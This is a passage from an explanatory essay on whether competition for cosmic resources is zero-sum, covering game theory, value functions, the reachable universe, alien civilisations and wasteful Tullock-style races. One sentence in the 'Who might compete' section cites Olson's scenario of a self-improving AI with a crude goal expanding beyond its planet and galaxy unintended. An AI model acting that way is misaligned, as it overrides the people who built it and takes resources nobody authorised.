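# Is competition for cosmic resources a zero-sum game, and what follows for races?

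## Zero-sum games and the resources within reach

Cosmic resources are the matter, energy and space beyond Earth that a party, such as a state, a company or a whole civilisation, could come to control and use. The supply is enormous but, according to current physics, finite. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach of anyone setting out from Earth today, and the number falls every year. Competition for these resources may seem zero-sum because a galaxy taken by one party is unavailable to everyone else. On this view, whatever one side gains another must lose, so the parties have nothing to offer each other.

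Whether the game is zero-sum depends on how good the outcome is for each party by its own standards, but the argument considers only how many galaxies each party gets. The two can differ because a second billion galaxies may matter less than the first, a rival may do something worthwhile with its share, or the struggle may destroy part of the prize. Stating exactly when the argument holds requires some terms from game theory.

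### Pure conflict and mixed motives

The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) defines a game as a mathematical model of a situation in which several decision makers, the players, each try to get the best outcome they can, knowing that the others are doing the same. A strategy is a player's complete plan for what to do in every position that might arise. This definition lets theorists treat a long contest as a single choice by each player. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), traces this approach to John von Neumann, who in 1928 reduced games with many turns to one round in which all players choose their strategies at once. Together, the strategies determine the outcome, or the odds of each outcome if chance plays a part. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player.

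In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. The total need not be zero, which is why game theorists also use the name "constant-sum". In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, made such games the core of a new field. The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates them with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who ride on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. Holmes wins a prize if they end up in different places and Moriarty wins it if they end up in the same one. With a prize worth 1, and Holmes's payoff written first in each cell, the game looks like this:

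| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Holmes stays on** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to 1. Neither man should be predictable, since if Holmes always got off, Moriarty would always meet him on the platform. Each does best to toss a fair coin, and then each wins half the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. The mathematician John Nash proved that every game with finitely many pure strategies (plans without coin tosses) has at least one Nash equilibrium, as the Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on Schelling's work recounts.

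A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. No such change is possible in the pursuit game, because any move from one cell to another gives one man exactly what it takes from the other. The two men therefore have nothing to negotiate. Schelling points out that threats and promises are useless too. Any message that helped Moriarty would hurt Holmes by the same amount, and Holmes can ignore it by tossing his coin whatever he hears.

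In another version of the game, the trains and stations are the same, but Holmes and Moriarty both gain if they meet and neither gains if they miss each other. Holmes would rather meet at the next station, and Moriarty would rather meet further down the line. Schelling describes this version in words, and the numbers below are one possible set of payoffs.

| | Moriarty gets off | Moriarty stays on |
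|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes stays on** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The total is 3 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Both meetings are Nash equilibria, but the two men disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, each man goes to his own favourite station two times out of three. They then meet only four times in nine, and each averages two thirds of a point, less than he would get by meeting at the other's favourite. Agreeing on either station would be a Pareto improvement over the third equilibrium, but each man has a reason to hold out for his own.

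Schelling called this a mixed-motive game because the parties' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. He thought nearly all real conflicts were of this kind, and that even among wars, only a war of complete extermination would be a pure conflict. Winning a mixed-motive game means doing well by one's own values, not doing better than the opponent. The idea is easy to miss. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalls a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had been Britain's defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies could share some interests, but he had assumed that those interests were separable from the conflict. Until he read the book, he had not grasped that the conflict itself could be non-zero-sum.

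The two tables describe the same railway with different payoffs. Similarly, competition for the same twenty billion galaxies could be zero-sum or not, depending on the payoffs.

### What the numbers mean

The payoffs above are partly arbitrary, but von Neumann and Morgenstern gave them a definite meaning by tying them to choices between gambles. If the best outcome a party could get in some game has a payoff of 1 and the worst has a payoff of 0, we can find the payoff of a middling outcome by offering the party a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. If the party's preferences are reasonably consistent, at some value of *p* it will not care which it gets, and that *p* is the middling outcome's payoff. When payoffs are found this way, the party will always prefer the gamble with the higher expected payoff, which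 is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary, like the choice of where to put zero on a thermometer. Multiplying all of a party's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the party's choices. Such a change is called a positive affine transformation, and *Game Theory* contains the proof that no other kind of change preserves those choices.

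If we multiply Moriarty's payoffs in the pursuit game by 5, some cells add up to 1 and others to 5, but neither man would behave differently and there is still nothing to negotiate. So the sensible test for a zero-sum game is whether *some* rescaling of each party's payoffs makes the total the same in every outcome. Contests over a fixed stock pass this test only under strict conditions. It is also meaningless to say that Holmes's 2 is twice Moriarty's 1, because each man has his own scale and their choices don't fix an exchange rate between the two.

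### Three shapes of value

On the simplest view, called linear value, a party's payoff grows in proportion to the resources it controls, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it would be to bring about a nearly ideal future, examines how value grows with resources under different moral views. A standard example of linear value is total utilitarianism without risk aversion, on which the value of the future is the sum of everyone's well-being, and a civilisation with ten times the resources can support ten times as many happy people.

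A party may instead have diminishing returns and value each further unit less than the last. If its payoff is, for example, the square root of the number of units it holds, the first 25 units raise the payoff from 0 to 5, and it needs another 75 units to add the next 5.

When value is bounded, the payoff approaches a ceiling as the party adds resources. For example, the formula *x*/(*x* + 25), where *x* is the number of units, gives 0.5 at 25 units and 0.8 at 100, and it never reaches 1. Both this formula and the square root have diminishing returns, but the square root has no ceiling, so a party on the square-root scale gets ten times the payoff from a hundred times the galaxies. A party that can get close to its ceiling with one well-run solar system has almost nothing to gain from other galaxies.

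In principle, value could also rise faster than resources, so that the second billion galaxies would be worth more than the first. Forethought finds such views very implausible and sets them aside. It also considers views with diminishing returns and no ceiling less plausible than views with a ceiling. Expected utility theory provides another argument for ceilings, since the most natural extension of its axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes requires payoffs to be bounded. These arguments don't establish what any actual state or company wants, since competitors need not follow a plausible moral theory.

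A party's attitude to risk depends on the shape of its value function. Its certainty equivalent for a gamble is the guaranteed amount of resources that it finds as good as the gamble. For example, suppose a party with square-root value is offered an even chance of 100 units or nothing. Its payoff is 10 (the square root of 100) if it wins and 0 if it loses, so its expected payoff is 5. A guaranteed 25 units also has a payoff of 5, so the certainty equivalent is 25 units, although the gamble yields 50 units on average. For the same gamble, the certainty equivalent is 50 units for a party with linear value and about 17 for one with the bounded formula above.

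A fight over a fixed stock may not be pure conflict. Suppose two parties compete for 100 units, and each values its share at the square root of the number of units it gets. They rank the possible divisions in opposite orders, since each always wants more for itself, but both would rather take 50 units for certain than toss a coin for all 100. Schelling noted in a footnote that once players can use chance, opposite rankings of the outcomes are not enough for pure conflict. The outcomes must also lie on a straight downward line when plotted with one player's utility on each axis.

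### How much is within reach

The expansion of the universe makes the supply of resources within reach finite, even though the universe as a whole could well be infinite. The space between distant galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate. Cosmologists attribute this acceleration to dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that permeates space. In the standard cosmological model, the density of dark energy never changes, and in the long run the distances between separate groups of galaxies double about every 12 billion years.

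This caps how far anything can travel. We can measure the distance on a grid that stretches with space, so that each galaxy stays at roughly the same place on it, and mark the grid in today's light-years. A beam of light leaving now covers about one light-year of grid in its first year. Once space has doubled in scale, it covers only half a light-year of grid per year, and after another doubling only a quarter. In each 12-billion-year stretch, the light covers half as much of the grid as in the one before, so even an endless journey covers only twice the distance of the first stretch. If the doubling time were always 12 billion years, the total would be 12 billion light-years divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 17.3 billion. The expansion is currently a little faster than that, and Ord's full calculation gives 16.5 billion light-years.

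Everything now beyond this distance is permanently out of reach. Cosmologists call the boundary the event horizon. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. Ord estimates that people could ever affect less than 5 per cent of the galaxies now observable.

Ord calls the region inside the boundary the "affectable universe". He multiplies its volume by a survey-based estimate of galaxy density to get 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because the estimate is rough. The estimate may omit many small, faint galaxies, and including them would raise the count and lower the average galaxy size.

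That limit applies to light. The universe reachable by a spacecraft leaving now is smaller, and its size depends on the craft's speed. A craft that averages a given fraction of light speed can cover that fraction of the distance light can, and volume grows with the cube of distance. At 80 per cent of light speed, a craft can therefore reach about half the matter that light can, and at 10 per cent, a thousandth. Maintaining speed also takes effort, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting craft and can reduce its range by as much as half. Most of the matter within reach may be unusable, because about 98 per cent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

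The stock of resources within reach also shrinks. The boundary moves inward by about one light-year per year, and an average of about three galaxies a year pass beyond it, in clumps because gravity holds galaxies together in groups. This is a loss of only about one part in 5 billion per year, and Ord sees little cause to rush. The first 1 per cent will be gone in some 50 million years, and about a fifth in a billion years. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group will be left, the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way and to one another.

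All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, which is now in some doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping the positions of almost 50 million galaxies, and its first three years of data suggest that dark energy is weakening. According to Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), the DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. The final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, do not quite fit the standard model either, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026).

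If dark energy is weakening, the expansion of the universe might one day reverse. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits one simple model of changing dark energy to the data and finds a 93.8 per cent probability, given the model and its starting assumptions, that the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. However, the universe does not collapse in the best-fitting version of the model, and the probability gives no date for a reversal. Gialamas also found that most of the evidence for change in the first-year DESI data disappeared when he left out the nearest supernovae, although the three-year data favour a change even without any supernovae. Calculations for the present day do not need revising, because Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports new evidence that the acceleration continues, against an earlier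 claim that it had stopped.

The supply of cosmic resources is probably finite even if dark energy behaves differently than the standard model assumes. Ord considers three alternatives. If dark energy thins out slowly enough for the expansion to keep accelerating, the number of reachable galaxies stays finite and the results are much the same. If the acceleration ends and the expansion continues more gently, the horizon vanishes and a traveller could pass any number of galaxies. But most matter may have decayed by the time anyone reached the farther ones, and in an endless universe any expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on every side, which would confine it to a finite region. If the universe collapses, the collapse would impose a deadline. The size of the supply and the steady yearly loss, however, depend on the standard model being roughly right.

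### Who might compete

Game theory treats each competitor as one player with one scale of payoffs. That is a simplification for a company and a bigger one for a state, whose citizens may want very different things from space.

The competitors visible today are states and companies. *Space governance*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that launching a kilogram into space cost about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. The United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have all passed laws that recognise private rights to resources in space. These competitors are after orbits, lunar sites and asteroids, which are negligible compared with 20 billion galaxies. Self-replicating probes connect the two scales. These small craft would use the material they find to build settlements and then more probes. If such craft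 are feasible, one brief burst of launches might settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whoever controlled those launches could fix the values and institutions of the settlements for a very long time. So the competitors may turn out to be groups with different ideas of what the universe is for, whichever states or companies they belong to.

Competitors could also be small. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2015) estimates that a single probe could start an expansion, provided it can copy itself and carries detailed enough instructions. He adds that a competitor could arise without anyone intending it, if a self-improving AI system had a crude goal, such as maximising its own performance, and no reason to stop at the edge of its home planet, solar system or galaxy.

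Rivals could also include civilisations that began elsewhere, though no one has seen any sign of one. Two civilisations at the present cosmic time can compete for the same galaxies only if their affectable regions overlap, which by Ord's figures means they are now no more than about 33 billion light-years apart. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible detection of an expanding civilisation would imply some limit on how far one's own could eventually spread, with a boundary where the two domains met. Rivals on Earth can talk, inspect each other and sign agreements before anyone launches, but bargaining between civilisations billions of light-years apart would mean waiting billions of years for a reply.

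## When a contest over a fixed stock is zero-sum

A contest for cosmic resources is a zero-sum game if five premises hold together:

1. The total stock is fixed.
2. The parties will claim all of it.
3. Each party has linear value.
4. No outcome is bad for every party, as a war that destroyed them all would be.
5. The contest itself uses up none of the stock.

Suppose two parties, A and B, compete for 100 units. If the total never changes, nothing goes unclaimed, no disaster wipes out both sides and fighting uses up no resources, then their holdings add up to 100 in every outcome. Suppose also that each party values units linearly and doesn't care what the other does with its share. We can then rescale each party's payoff to equal the number of units it holds, so the payoffs add up to 100 too. The same is true of expected payoffs when the outcome is uncertain, so A can raise its expected payoff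 only by lowering B's by the same amount.

The conclusion can fail if any one premise does. If the stock can grow from 100 units to 150, an even split gives each party 75 instead of 50. If 10 units are unclaimed, A can take them and B loses nothing.

The possibility of disaster has a similar effect. Suppose the parties fight for everything with equal chances, and there is a 10 per cent risk that the fight leaves both with nothing. Each can expect 45 units from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives A between 45 and 55. If there is no such risk but each side uses up 10 units in the fight, each can expect 40, and both would prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60. When both parties value resources linearly, the range of acceptable divisions is as wide as their combined expected loss from fighting, which is 10 units in the first case and 20 in the second.

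Of the five premises, only linear value concerns what the parties want. The other four concern what happens to the resources, and the payoffs need not have a fixed sum even if all four are true.

### A fixed sum of resources or of payoffs

In everyday speech, "zero-sum" usually describes a transfer. Theft moves property without creating any, and an election moves power. The essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* points out that such transfers may be far from zero-sum in payoffs. A commenter on the essay proposes naming the quantity whose sum is fixed, as in "zero-sum in dollars". By that usage, a contest that meets the other four premises is zero-sum in galaxies, whatever the parties want them for.

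The distinction affects how a party should play. In a zero-sum game, a party can safely assume that its opponent will try to hurt it as much as possible, because any loss to one side is an equal gain to the other. In a contest that is zero-sum only in galaxies, a party that reasons this way may reject divisions that would suit both sides.

Two parties who each prefer more to less always have opposed interests over how to divide the 100 units, provided the divisions are certain rather than gambles. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundance could reduce conflict, makes this point with logarithmic value, where each doubling of a party's holdings is worth the same. If the division moves from 50–50 to 90–10, the winner gains about 0.85 of a doubling and the loser loses about 2.3 doublings. The loser loses more than the winner gains, but each party still wants the larger share.

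Gambles can remove this opposition, as they did for the two square-root parties in the previous section. The table compares an even split with a fair coin toss for the whole stock under four shapes of value. Each row uses a different scale, so numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Value of *x* units | 50 units for certain | Even chance of 100 or nothing | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* | 50 | 50 | None |
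| Diminishing returns: √*x* | 7.07 | 5 | The split |
| Bounded: *x*/(*x* + 25) | 0.67 | 0.40 | The split |
| Increasing returns: *x*² | 2,500 | 5,000 | The toss |

If each party's value is linear in its share of the stock, tossing a coin for all of it and splitting it evenly are equally good for both, so neither gains from choosing one over the other. Both prefer the toss when returns are increasing and half the stock is worth only a quarter as much to them as all of it.

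One party with curved value is enough to create a common interest. If A has linear value and B has square-root value, they could agree that A takes 60 units and B takes 40. A gets more than the 50 it would expect from the toss, and B's payoff is 6.32 instead of an expected 5. B gives up 10 units on average to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

The argument does not strictly need the premise of linear value. Suppose A has square-root value and B's payoff from *x* units is 10 − √(100 − *x*). B's increasing returns then exactly mirror A's diminishing returns, so the payoffs add up to 10 in every division, and B prefers the toss by as much as A prefers the split. Two real parties would be very unlikely to match like this. A less contrived exception is two parties who each care only about holding more than half. If an even split counts as half a win, their contest is zero-sum although neither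 has linear value.

How close a contest is to zero-sum also depends on the size of the stakes. A reader of *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* notes that someone with logarithmic value and £10,000 treats an even chance of another £100 much like a certain £50, since value is nearly linear over small changes. The same holds for a party with square-root value. If it already has 50 units, an even chance of one more is worth about 0.499 guaranteed units to it, almost the full average of 0.5. The toss for everything, however, is worth a guaranteed amount equal to only half its average. Two such parties are therefore close to pure conflict when they dispute one galaxy, but far from it when they gamble for all of them. This makes intuitions from small territorial disputes a poor guide to a contest for everything.

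### The theorem on strictly competitive games

A proper test for pure conflict has to include gambles. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009) proved what such a test implies. They call a two-player game strictly competitive if any change in the players' strategies either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other. The strategies include mixed ones, in which a player chooses at random with any odds it likes.

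According to the theorem, every strictly competitive game is a rescaled zero-sum game. If *u* and *v* are the two players' payoffs, then *v* = *c* − *ku* in every outcome, for some constant *c* and some positive constant *k*. The converse also holds, because under this equation any change that raises one player's payoff lowers the other's.

Adler and colleagues give two proofs, one of which uses little more than averages. They rescale the payoffs so that each player's worst outcome is 0 and best is 1. One player's best outcome must also be the other's worst. Otherwise, moving from the second player's worst outcome to the first player's best would help the second player without hurting the first.

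If the game is zero-sum, the rescaled payoffs should add up to 1 in every outcome. Suppose they don't, and let X be the outcome whose total is furthest from 1. By randomising between the strategies that lead to the first player's best and worst outcomes, the players can create a gamble that gives the first player the same expected payoff as X. Because the game is strictly competitive, the second player must also be indifferent between the gamble and X, so the gamble's average total is as far from 1 as X's. But the gamble sometimes ends in the first player's best outcome, where the total is exactly 1, and no outcome has a total further from 1 than X's. The gamble's average total must therefore be closer to 1 than X's, which is a contradiction.

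The result would be much easier to prove if the players could act on the same coin flips, since they could then produce any mixture of outcomes. Adler and colleagues assume only that each player can randomise separately. This assumption suits hostile parties, who may have no random device that both trust. Game theorists had long believed the result. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), who also prove a more general version, trace the idea to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and an explicit statement by Robert Aumann in 1987.

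For a contest over resources, the theorem implies that either the payoffs lie on a falling straight line, or some move from one combination of strategies to another is a Pareto improvement. The parties may not need that improvement, however. If two parties with square-root utility would settle on 50 units each anyway, they gain nothing from knowing that a coin toss would be worse for both.

The theorem applies only to two players. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* notes that any two-player game can become part of a three-player zero-sum game. We can add a bystander who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The three payoffs then always add up to zero, but the original players keep all their common interests. So when three or more parties share a fixed total, two of them can still gain together at the expense of the rest.

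### Whether others would take what humanity leaves

The premise that the parties will claim everything seems reasonable if self-replicating probes take few resources to build, since there would be little reason to leave a galaxy alone. It could also be true because someone else might take whatever humanity leaves. Maxime Riché explores this idea in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. His Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that, when making decisions, we should assume that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them.

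If the hypothesis is true, human expansion mostly redistributes resources that someone would have used anyway. Suppose other civilisations would have taken a fraction *s* of humanity's share, and an observer values a unit of resources at 1 in human hands and *w* in theirs. Each unit that humanity takes then adds 1 − *sw* to the value of the universe by that observer's standards. In an empty universe, *s* is 0 and each unit adds its full value. Riché quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who thinks one could reasonably put the chance of aliens settling our region at 90 per cent and expect them to produce similar value. With *s* at 0.9 and *w* at 1, each unit adds only 0.1. With the same *s*, each unit adds 1 if the observer sees no value in what the aliens do (*w* = 0), and 1.9 if alien use is as bad as human use is good (*w* = −1).

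Riché calls the claim that *w* is close to 1 the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis. One argument for it is that we know little about how human ancestry affects what a civilisation eventually does. Another is that the conditions that produce spacefaring species may be narrow enough to make them alike. An argument against it is that human descendants seem more likely than aliens to act on the particular values that humans hold. If both hypotheses hold, an impartial observer would consider preventing human extinction much less important than improving what a surviving civilisation does with its resources.

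The hypothesis does not make a contest between two parties on Earth zero-sum. Suppose A and B could have 50 units each but quarrel for so long that each ends up with 30. The other 40 units either stay empty or go to a third civilisation, C. If A and B care only about their own holdings, each loses 20 units either way. If C takes whatever A and B do not, the total claimed is always 100, but it is split among three parties, and A and B share an interest in not losing ground to C.

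Whether the hypothesis is true depends mainly on how common expanding civilisations are. If they arise independently, and on average *D* of them could reach a given galaxy, the chance that at least one could reach it is 1 − e^(−*D*). That is about 1 per cent when *D* is 0.01, 63 per cent when it is 1 and 95 per cent when it is 3. So the universe goes from nearly empty to nearly full as *D* rises 300-fold, a small range compared with the uncertainty about *D*.

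*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) shows how large that uncertainty is. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that we see no other civilisations although there are so many stars. Estimates of their number often use the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate of star formation by factors such as the fraction of planets where life begins. Some of these factors are uncertain by tens of orders of magnitude. A single best guess for each factor may suggest a crowded galaxy, but when the paper uses the full ranges, it finds a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe, before counting the absence of visible aliens as evidence.

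Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that this calculation ignores the one civilisation we know about, our own. They follow the physicist Daniel Whitmire in treating our existence as evidence about how likely life is. A common view holds that it tells us nothing, because only a planet with observers can ask the question. Whitmire compares our existence to a coin that has already landed heads many times, which is still evidence about whether the coin is fair. By this reasoning, a theory that makes even one civilisation very unlikely is probably false. Baak and Snoek therefore rule out any theory that predicts fewer than 0.051 civilisations in the observable universe, since it would give humanity less than a 5 per cent chance of existing. In their version of the calculation, this lowers the probability that the expected number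 of civilisations is below one from 26 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

This supports saturation less than it may appear to. The expected number includes humanity, and if it is exactly one, the chance that anyone else exists is only 42 per cent. In addition, a civilisation starting now could reach less than 5 per cent of observable galaxies, so with one civilisation per observable universe, *D* is under 0.05 and a given galaxy has less than a 5 per cent chance of attracting another claimant. Baak and Snoek also count civilisations that send detectable signals, and few of those may ever expand.

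A stronger case for saturation comes from the timing of humanity's appearance. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Hanson, Martin and colleagues assume that advanced life must pass several very unlikely steps. The chance of having passed *n* such steps grows as the *n*-th power of time, so most advanced life should appear on long-lived planets far in the future. Humanity then looks strangely early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising, so advanced life has to appear before that happens. They estimate that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The upper figure is about 0.15 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies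 that Ord counts within our reach.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* tests that result under several theories of how to reason from one's own existence. The self-indication assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and it makes it almost certain that there are many expanding civilisations in our future. The self-sampling assumption treats us as a random pick from the observers who actually exist. Under its main version, the report's probability that there are no such civilisations is about 85 per cent, contrary to Hanson and colleagues. The answer also depends heavily on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If it is certain that they can, even the self-sampling assumption implies that we probably have rivals.

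Civilisations could also be common without claiming much. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, applies a principle of "radical mundanity", which favours a galaxy with a modest number of civilisations, none of them able or willing to build on an enormous scale. He expects that no civilisation will colonise a large fraction of the Galaxy, even with robotic probes. This would explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, and it would leave most resources unclaimed. But these limits have to hold for nearly every civilisation, since a single exception with self-replicating probes could fill the space the others left.

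The hypothesis is therefore plausible but too uncertain to rely on. The probability of saturation ranges from low to nearly certain depending on which theory of observers one accepts, and there is no consensus on which theory is correct.

### Measuring the distance from zero-sum

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, but a contest can be nearly zero-sum or hardly zero-sum at all. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, use a simple way of splitting any two-player game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If the payoffs in some outcome are *a* and *b*, then

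*a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

*b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

In a two-player game, each player's payoff equals half the sum of the two payoffs, plus or minus half the difference between them. Half the sum is the same for both players, so that part of the game is purely cooperative. Half the difference is a gain for one player and an equal loss for the other, so that part is zero-sum.

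Suppose two linear parties each choose whether to share 100 units or grab them. If both share, each gets 50. If only one grabs, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both grab, they destroy 40 units in the struggle and get 30 each.

| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Half the sum | Half the difference (A's gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 50, 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Only A grabs | 80, 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Only B grabs | 20, 80 | 50 | −30 |
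| Both grab | 30, 30 | 30 | 0 |

If the struggle destroyed nothing, half the sum would be 50 in every row and the game would be zero-sum. Because the struggle does destroy some of the stock, half the sum varies by 20 units, while half the difference varies by 60. If we use these ranges as a rough measure, the game is three-quarters conflict. Whatever the other does, each party does better by grabbing, so both grab and end up with 30 each. Although the game is fairly close to zero-sum, each party loses 40 per cent of what it could have had.

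Kalai and Kalai also use the split to work out a fair settlement. The parties choose the outcome with the highest total, and one pays the other according to who would win the zero-sum part. In the example, the best total is 100 and neither side has an advantage in the zero-sum part, so each gets 50 and neither pays the other.

Their shorter paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), has a less symmetrical case. Two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor went to the airport, the two would earn $600 and $80. Under the proposed settlement, the first vendor pays the second $160 to go there,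 which leaves them with $440 and $240. The number of customers is the same throughout, but competition leaves the airport's customers unserved and sends half of the beach's customers to the vendor who makes less from them.

The method requires payoffs in a common currency that the players can transfer to each other. Without one, the split depends on arbitrary choices of scale. For example, in the version of the sharing game where fighting destroys nothing, doubling A's payoffs doesn't change A's preferences. But half the sum is now 75 if both share, 90 if only A grabs and 60 if only B does. By this calculation, the players have a common interest in letting A grab, though B has no such interest.

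For parties with linear value, units of resources can serve as the currency. For square-root parties, there is no fixed exchange rate, because giving away one unit lowers the payoff of a party with 100 units by about 0.05, while receiving it raises the payoff of a party with none by 1. The method can therefore measure how far growth, unclaimed resources, disaster and waste move a contest away from zero-sum, but not how far diminishing returns do. Kalai and Kalai acknowledge that requiring transferable payoffs rules out many important applications. The settlement also depends on binding agreements, which rival powers may be unable to make.

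*Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) also criticises the split, because it mixes payoffs that players can influence with payoffs that they can't. Suppose B receives a bonus of 20 units whenever A shares. The bonus raises half the sum of the payoffs, the measure of common interest, by 10 in those outcomes. But B can't control whether it gets the bonus and A doesn't benefit from it, so neither has a new reason to act differently. It makes sense to leave out such payoffs when predicting what the parties will do without an agreement, but an estimate of what an agreement could be worth needs to include them, because B would pay A to share.

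*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) separates out these payoffs and divides the rest of the game more finely. Some games have the same incentives as a zero-sum game even though the players' interests aren't opposed. For example, suppose that whenever one party grabs, it gains 10 units and the other loses 40. If both share, each has 50, and if both grab, each has 20. Each party has the same reason to grab as if grabbing moved 10 units from one side to the other. Rivals may therefore behave as they would in pure conflict even when both would be far better off sharing.

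## How a race to settle uses up what it is for

A race to settle space uses up some of the resources at stake, contrary to the premise that competition leaves the total unchanged. Speed takes energy, and settlers who burn matter to arrive first have less of it afterwards. Estimates of the loss range from a negligible fraction of the resources to most of them, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how often settlers must stop, refuel and race again.

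### The Tullock contest

Economists model wasteful competition as a contest, a game in which parties spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize or their share of it. *Rent Seeking* (2017) credits the economist Gordon Tullock with recognising that competition for a prize causes a loss to society, because people spend resources trying to win it and produce nothing by doing so. In Tullock's model, a party's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a party that spends 30 while its rivals spend 70 has a 30 per cent chance. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the same formula can describe a division of the prize, with each party's share in proportion to its spending.

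Suppose *n* equal parties with linear value compete for a prize worth *V*. If one party spends *x* and all of them together spend *X*, that party's expected payoff is

*Vx*/*X* − *x*

One more unit of spending costs the party 1 and adds *V*(*X* − *x*)/*X*² to its expected winnings. It does best to keep spending until this gain has fallen to 1. In equilibrium equal parties all spend the same, so *X* = *nx* and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. Each party therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend

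*nx* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*

For a prize of 100 units, this gives the following results:

| Number of parties | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Two parties together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90 per cent of it. They would all be better off if they all spent less, but each could then gain by spending more. If two parties competing for a prize of 100 spend 1 each, each expects to gain 49. One of them could raise its spending to 9, win 90 per cent of the time and expect to gain 81. The other would then have a similar reason to spend more. Their spending is stable only when each spends 25, because neither can then gain by changing its own amount.

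A large prize also attracts more contenders. In Corchón's survey, parties keep joining as long as they gain more from competing than from their best alternative. If that alternative is worth a ten-thousandth of the prize, 100 parties join and use up 99 per cent of the prize's value by competing.

Less is wasted when spending has less influence on who wins. In one version of the model, the chance of winning depends on the square root of spending, so a party that spends four times as much as its rival is only twice as likely to win. Two equal parties then waste a quarter of the prize between them instead of half.

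Unequal strength reduces the waste too. Suppose A gets four times as much effect as B from each unit it spends. By Corchón's formulas, both spend 16 units and A wins 80 per cent of the time. A expects to gain 64 units, which is more than it would get from an even split, while B expects to gain only 4. A much stronger party may therefore prefer the contest, even though the two sides use up 32 units between them.

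These results assume that value rises in proportion to the size of the prize. In *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, Dickson (2022) finds that when returns diminish strongly enough, the parties can waste a smaller proportion of a large prize than of a small one.

### Burning what one already holds

The basic model puts no limit on how much a party can use, but no party can use up half of 20 billion galaxies before it owns any. The first launches from Earth can use up at most the solar system. Heavy losses would have to come later, from settlers who burn resources they have already won to win more.

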